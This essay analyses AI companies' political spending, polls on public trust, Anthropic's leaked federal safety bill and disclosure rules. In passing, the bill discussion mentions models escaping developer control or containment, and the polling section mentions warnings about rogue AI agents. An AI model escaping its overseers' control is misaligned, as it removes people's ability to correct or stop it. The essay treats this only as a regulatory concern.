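AI developers know more than outsiders about what their models can do, so lawmakers and voters depend partly on them for information about risk. The companies and their leaders also pay to influence the rules based on that information. Leading the Future's spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, argued in Politico's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026) that conflicting state laws would hurt America's chances in an AI race with China. Anthropic argues that the most capable models need independent evaluation. Both have money at stake, and few voters can check either claim, so voters have to decide how much to trust the speaker.

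A financial interest does not make a company's claim false, since the company may sincerely want a rule that also benefits it. But a cynical company can give the same amount to the same group and offer the same explanation.

### Four readings of the money

On the capture reading, companies spend to get weak rules, or rules that mainly burden their rivals. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how this could happen in the United States. Fifteen pointed to agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that regulation would be absent or weak, or would favor some goals at the expense of others.

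The interviews record informed opinion and cannot show that any company changed a law. New York's RAISE Act illustrates how hard that is to prove. Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded lawmakers to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Leading the Future then supported the final law while still opposing Alex Bores, who had pushed for a stronger one. The outcome suited the industry, but Hochul's changes also brought the law closer to California's, and these events do not show that Leading the Future's money caused the changes.

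Companies that pay to promote rules on themselves may be showing that they mean what they say. Economists call an action a costly signal if an insincere party would find it too expensive to copy. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action equals about 0.003 percent of the $1.3 trillion valuation the company was aiming for in November (Sos, 2026, *Anthropic to give $50M to charity, as it seeks $1.3 trillion valuation*). A company that cared nothing about safety would also pay $40 million for a reputation for safety if that reputation brought in even $100 million of extra profit.

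A rule that delayed a leading model by a month might cost its developer more than all its political giving. Support for a specific, binding rule is therefore better evidence than a donation that a company means what it says about governance, especially if the company keeps supporting the rule once it is close to becoming law.

Political spending may be an answer to opponents' money. Suppose lawmakers pay attention to each side in proportion to its spending. If one side spends $50 million and the other nothing, lawmakers hear only the first. If both spend $50 million, lawmakers hear them equally, as they would if neither spent anything. Neither side can safely stop alone, even if both would prefer that neither spend. The formation of Public First Action in response to Leading the Future fits this account.

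The New York race fits it less well, because the groups supporting Bores spent roughly twice as much as Leading the Future spent against him. Defensive spending can escalate, since each side may try to outspend the other instead of matching it. Sledge calculated that the two networks put $21.3 million into that one primary, or 42 percent of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries.

Large employers have long given to local causes, and an AI company with thousands of workers in a city has the same reasons as any other employer to care about local buses and housing. This is the most natural explanation for the Muni gifts, because Airbnb gave the same amount and unions supported the same tax. It explains very little of the money in the fight over federal AI law, where the donors' own products are at issue.

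A single donor can have several of these motives at once. The table lists evidence that would make each reading more or less likely.

| Reading | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Private requests to lawmakers that are weaker than public positions; rules that spare the donor | Support for rules that cost the donor more than its rivals |
| Costly sign of sincerity | Support for a binding rule that lasts when the rule becomes expensive | Requests to dilute the rule as it nears passage |
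| Answer to opponents' money | Spending that rises and falls with the opponents'; support for limits on everyone | Spending far above the opponents', or after they stop |
| Civic membership | Gifts similar to those of employers with no stake in AI rules | Gifts concentrated on officials who decide AI rules |

Most of this evidence lies in companies' conduct over time and in documents they don't intend to publish. Campaign filings list the amounts, which fit several of the readings equally well.

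### Distrust came before most of the spending

Public trust in AI companies was already low before their political spending began, which suggests that the spending did not destroy it. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It* cites an August 2023 YouGov poll in which 82 percent of voters said they did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. Public Citizen campaigns for stricter rules, and the AI Policy Institute, which co-sponsored the poll, also favors regulation. But the Pew Research Center, which takes no side, found similar distrust in April 2025, four months before Leading the Future's launch. Fifty-nine percent of the public and 55 percent of the experts Pew surveyed had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

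In September 2026, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Forty-five percent had none, and 3 percent had a lot. Pew asked about confidence in the companies, while Quinnipiac asked about trust in their leaders, so the difference between Pew's 59 percent and Quinnipiac's 74 percent does not show that trust fell by 15 points. Quinnipiac also polled after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, which could have lowered trust even if politics had no effect.

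The public is unhappy with both AI and the companies that sell it. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five differently worded surveys and finds more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, nearly three in four Americans thought technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm (International Business Times, *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI*, 2026).

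In a poll that Politico commissioned in April 2026, only 9 percent of adults had heard of Leading the Future, the main AI super PAC, compared with 48 percent for the National Rifle Association. Public First, an independent research firm unrelated to the political network of the same name, surveyed 2,035 adults for the poll, according to Guavy's *Industry Backed Groups Face Public Trust Crisis Amid Midterm Elections*. When asked who was spending the most on the midterms, the largest share, 29 percent, wrongly chose the oil and gas industry. Leading the Future was so little known that it cannot have done much by then to change most people's opinion of AI companies.

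The same poll suggests that the money hurts the candidates it supports once voters know about it. Respondents were much less likely to choose a hypothetical candidate backed by a group seeking looser AI rules than one backed by a group seeking stricter rules. In October, Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported a poll in which voters in key states objected more to AI money than to money from the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a far better-known donor. Such poll questions tell respondents who is paying, but real campaigns often do not. The questions also leave out party loyalty, which seems to have mattered more than AI money in November.

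The hypothetical contests favor Public First's position over Leading the Future's, but voters may not welcome either group's spending. Politico's *Poll* (2026), another article on the April survey, reports that 72 percent of Americans agreed that there was too much money in politics and 5 percent disagreed. Majorities in both parties considered special-interest spending a form of corruption that the law should restrict. People who believe that may object to a donor even if they like the donor's policy.

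Republicans and Democrats have also diverged in their opinions of the companies. In the Axios Harris reputation rankings, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026). Brockman's gift to Leading the Future could have contributed, but the gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X, so an industry-wide change is a better explanation. The presidency changed parties in the same period.

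These polls are of little help to a company that wants to earn trust through its politics. Quinnipiac asked about AI company leaders as a group, and most people probably don't know which company funds which side. But 86 percent of the same respondents wanted companies to meet independent safety standards, a check that doesn't depend on trusting anyone in the industry, even if that slowed development.

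### Whether voters use what they learn about donors

The Supreme Court relied on disclosure to protect voters, which assumes that voters can use the information. The best-known evidence that they can do so comes from California. In November 1988, Californians voted on five competing insurance measures, backed by insurers, trial lawyers and consumer advocates. Arthur Lupia surveyed 339 voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls and published the results in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994).

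Lupia compared voters who knew a great deal about the measures with two groups who knew little. The group that knew which measures the insurance industry supported voted much as the well-informed voters did. The group that knew neither the details nor the industry's position voted differently. A voter who distrusted insurers could therefore decide to vote against a measure because the industry supported it, without reading the text.

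This was a survey in one county, so the voters who knew the industry's position may have differed from the rest in other ways. Experiments avoid that problem by assigning the information at random. For *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed people an attack advertisement from an outside group and randomly varied what they said about the group's donors. People who learned more about the financial interests behind the advertisement tended to discount its message.

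The experiment applies most directly to super PAC advertising. Viewers can't tell from names like Leading the Future or Public First that AI investors or AI researchers are paying, so information about donors could change how they respond. But participants learned about the donors when they saw the advertisement, whereas a real voter may see it in May and never read the July filing.

Lupia's finding should apply to measures about the donor's own product. If the chatbot initiative had reached the ballot, a busy parent would have learned something useful from knowing that OpenAI had paid $10 million to support it. The finding applies poorly to the transit tax because Anthropic and OpenAI have no well-known position on buses, so voters could not infer much from their support. A donor's name helps voters only when they know what the donor wants, and in 2026 many did not know that AI super PACs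 existed.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 18 days before the election, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. By then, the company had been asking Congress for stronger AI safety rules for months. The leak let outsiders compare the company's public position with the text it gave lawmakers, which they could not do from campaign filings.

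The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

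Anthropic took the damage and casualty figures from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that developers must plan for. The draft would instead use them to decide when the government may act. Under the draft, a court could not block a model expected to enable a cyberattack that caused $900 million in damage and injured nobody, or a model whose danger was serious but not yet imminent.

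Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators to assess companies' models. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, identified several ways in which Anthropic's version was weaker:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, without meeting federal standards or obtaining a license.
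- The court would give no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluator. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the text does not mention the harm from leaving the model available.
- State legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could update the rules.

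The first of these matters a great deal because developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Developers would have an obvious reason to choose a lenient evaluator over a strict one, and the government would then rely heavily on the chosen evaluator's findings to decide whether to go to court.

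The draft was weaker in some respects, but Hashim credited it with good requirements for companies' security and with provisions on models that escape containment and on AI that automates AI research. Its preemption of state safety laws largely matched the FRONTIER Act's. Both would override laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act while leaving child safety laws in place.

#### The company's reply

An Anthropic spokesperson first defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, called the draft's preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026)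 reproduces most of Cimino's statement and responds to it point by point.

Cimino said congressional offices had asked to see what Anthropic's policy framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He said states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down its models. He also acknowledged it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds.

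On preemption, Cimino argued that some members of Congress would not pass a bill that left state laws untouched. That is credible, since House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told CNBC that overriding state laws was "going to be the foundation of anything we do". Anthropic may have been offering what it thought could pass. Mowshowitz replied that a company's own draft becomes the starting point for negotiations, so compromising in the draft gives away too much. His reply is a good one because opponents of regulation would presumably ask for further concessions.

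The two also disagreed about emergencies. Cimino compared the court process to the one for urgent workplace dangers and said the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz pointed out that under workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wanted the government to be able to take down a dangerous model before arguing about it.

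Anthropic had recently experienced such power. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. After that, Anthropic could sincerely want both strict safety rules and a requirement that a judge approve their enforcement in advance. A temporary block followed by a quick court hearing would address both concerns, and the draft's critics had reason to ask why Anthropic had not proposed this.

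Amodei took a different position from the spokesperson in December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports him saying that he had not read the text, that his team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete document, and that the document's preemption language was too broad. He added that the company's position on regulation had not changed and that he would join its lobbying in person. He deserves credit for admitting mistakes. But if the chief executive of a company that has made AI regulation central to its identity did not read the federal law it proposed, outsiders have less reason to treat his essays as a guide to what its lobbyists request.

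#### How the readings fare

The draft is the strongest evidence for reading Anthropic's politics as regulatory capture. It fits two of the concerns in Wei and colleagues' interviews, because a ready-made bill can set the agenda and this one would have produced weak enforcement. It is also hard to reconcile with the company's donations. Anthropic was funding Public First Action, which opposes preemption without a strong federal standard, while offering lawmakers preemption in exchange for a standard many safety advocates considered weak.

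The evidence does not support the most cynical version of that reading. The draft would have imposed real duties on Anthropic, and nothing in the accounts of it suggests that they would have fallen mainly on smaller rivals. Its most criticized provisions protect developers in general from the government. Hashim concluded that Anthropic was now focused on protecting itself after the executive branch targeted it. That explains the draft better than a secret wish for no regulation, although the draft would have made a dangerous model equally hard to block whatever the motive.

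The episode also weakens the case for treating the $40 million as a costly sign of sincerity. Gold (2026) observed in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that a company long seen as the one promoting safety found itself on the defensive. The company's promise to revise the text is some evidence of good faith, but it came only after publication. The next version will be more informative, particularly if it gives Commerce the power to license evaluators.

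The same test should apply to OpenAI, Google and Meta. No comparable federal draft from any of them appears to have leaked, so Anthropic may look worse partly because outsiders have seen more of its lobbying. The nearest equivalent is OpenAI's chatbot initiative, which was public from the start and weaker than the bill the company later endorsed. Meta has openly funded groups that oppose state AI rules, so a weak private proposal from Meta would contradict its public position less.

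### Fifty million dollars for Bay Area nonprofits

A week after the election, Anthropic announced $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits. The money is going into a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation. In such a fund, the donor gives up ownership of the money and recommends grants, while the charity that holds the fund makes the final decisions. The law sets no deadline for spending the money, but Anthropic and the foundation have promised to grant all of it by the end of 2027.

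The first four grants total $500,000, or 1 percent of the commitment. They go to a food bank, a charity that serves free meals in the Tenderloin neighborhood, a winter shelter and a toy program that firefighters run. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, said the company wanted to make sure its success "expands opportunity, not widens the gaps that already exist".

Charitable donations cannot legally pay for a candidate's campaign, but they can still serve political ends. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand and colleagues, 2020) examined grants from the foundations of large US corporations. It found that a foundation gave more to charities in a congressional district when the district's representative joined a committee that mattered to the company, and less after the representative left Congress. Nonprofits were also more likely to receive grants if a politician sat on their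 board. The paper estimated that 6.3 percent of corporate charitable giving was politically motivated, an amount 2.5 times what companies' political action committees gave and equal to 35 percent of federal lobbying spending.

These results are strong evidence that some corporate charity follows political power, because a district's need for food banks does not change when its representative switches committees. They are only suggestive about Anthropic, because an average across many companies does not reveal the motive for one gift. Applying the 6.3 percent to $50 million would give about $3 million, but the true political share could be zero or much higher. The study also concerned members of Congress, while Anthropic's gift is concentrated in one city, where it has its headquarters and more than 2,500 employees.

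The study does offer a way to test whether the gift had a political motive. Such a motive becomes more likely if the remaining $49.5 million goes disproportionately to nonprofits whose boards include city officials, legislators or their relatives. The first four recipients don't show that pattern. The firefighters' union is active in city elections, but funding toys for children who have lost their homes seems an unlikely way to seek its endorsement. Outsiders would need a full list of the grants to run the test. The foundation's tax return will name the organizations it supports, but it does not have to identify the fund behind each grant, so Anthropic or the foundation would have to publish the list.

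The gift's timing fits the planned sale of shares. Sos reported the gift alongside Anthropic's preparations for one of the largest public offerings in history, which would make many employees rich in a region where housing is already expensive. A company in that position has good reason to fear local resentment, and $50 million is a modest amount to spend on reducing it.

However, Anthropic was already providing AI tools and training to nonprofits in May through Tipping Point Community (2026), an antipoverty group. Daniela Amodei spoke at the group's annual benefit and used much the same language about San Francisco's unequal opportunities. This makes it less likely that the company became interested in local charity just before selling shares, although the cash commitment was far larger than anything known from May.

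The best explanation for the $50 million so far is therefore ordinary civic participation, with a reputational benefit that any employer would welcome. The money provides very little evidence about whether Anthropic's claims on AI regulation are reliable, since a company can give generously to a food bank and still ask Congress for a weak law.

### What shareholders can learn

Selling shares to the public will make Anthropic disclose much more about its business, but not necessarily about its politics. A company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares, then publish regular reports. Both must cover material information, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. For an AI developer, new regulation would usually qualify, and so would a serious government investigation.

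Political gifts usually will not qualify as material because they are too small. Anthropic's known company gifts to Public First Action, the Muni campaign and the housing bond total $41 million, which would be about 0.003% of a $1.3 trillion valuation. A smaller gift could still be material if it created a large legal risk, for instance by breaking the ban on political contributions from federal contractors.

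No federal securities rule requires a listed company to publish its political spending. A group of law professors asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to write such a rule in 2011, but since late 2015 Congress has repeatedly used its annual spending laws to bar the commission from completing one. Election laws still apply to listed companies, but investors may never learn of the companies' gifts to 501(c)(4) groups and trade associations.

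This gap undermines an assumption in *Citizens United*. The majority argued that prompt online disclosure would help shareholders object to a company's political spending through "the procedures of corporate democracy", but shareholders can't object to a gift they don't know about. They may also lack the votes. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the voting power, so other shareholders can submit a proposal for more disclosure but cannot pass it without his support.

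Even a strict rule on corporate spending would not cover executives' personal gifts, such as Brockman's and Amodei's, because these were not company expenses. Investors would still have a reason to care about them, as the dispute among OpenAI's staff over Brockman's gift showed.

Companies can fill these gaps voluntarily. Google and Meta, which are already listed, have published information about their trade association memberships and state campaign contributions for years. This information helps, but a list of memberships alone does not show how much a company paid each group or what the group did with the money.

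Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to publish a complete list of their political gifts. Anthropic announced both of its donations to Public First Action but left the restriction out of the first announcement. OpenAI has stated that no outside political group speaks for it, but that statement does not list the company's gifts.

Under a useful disclosure policy, a company would report the date, recipient, amount and any restrictions for every political gift above a modest amount, including gifts to nonprofits. It would also publish the text of bills it drafts for lawmakers. This would be unusual in any industry, and companies could object that lawmakers need some privacy to negotiate, but they could reasonably wait to publish until a bill is introduced. Publishing the drafts would do more than disclosing another donation to help the public believe what companies say about regulation, because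 readers could check the text against the companies' promises.
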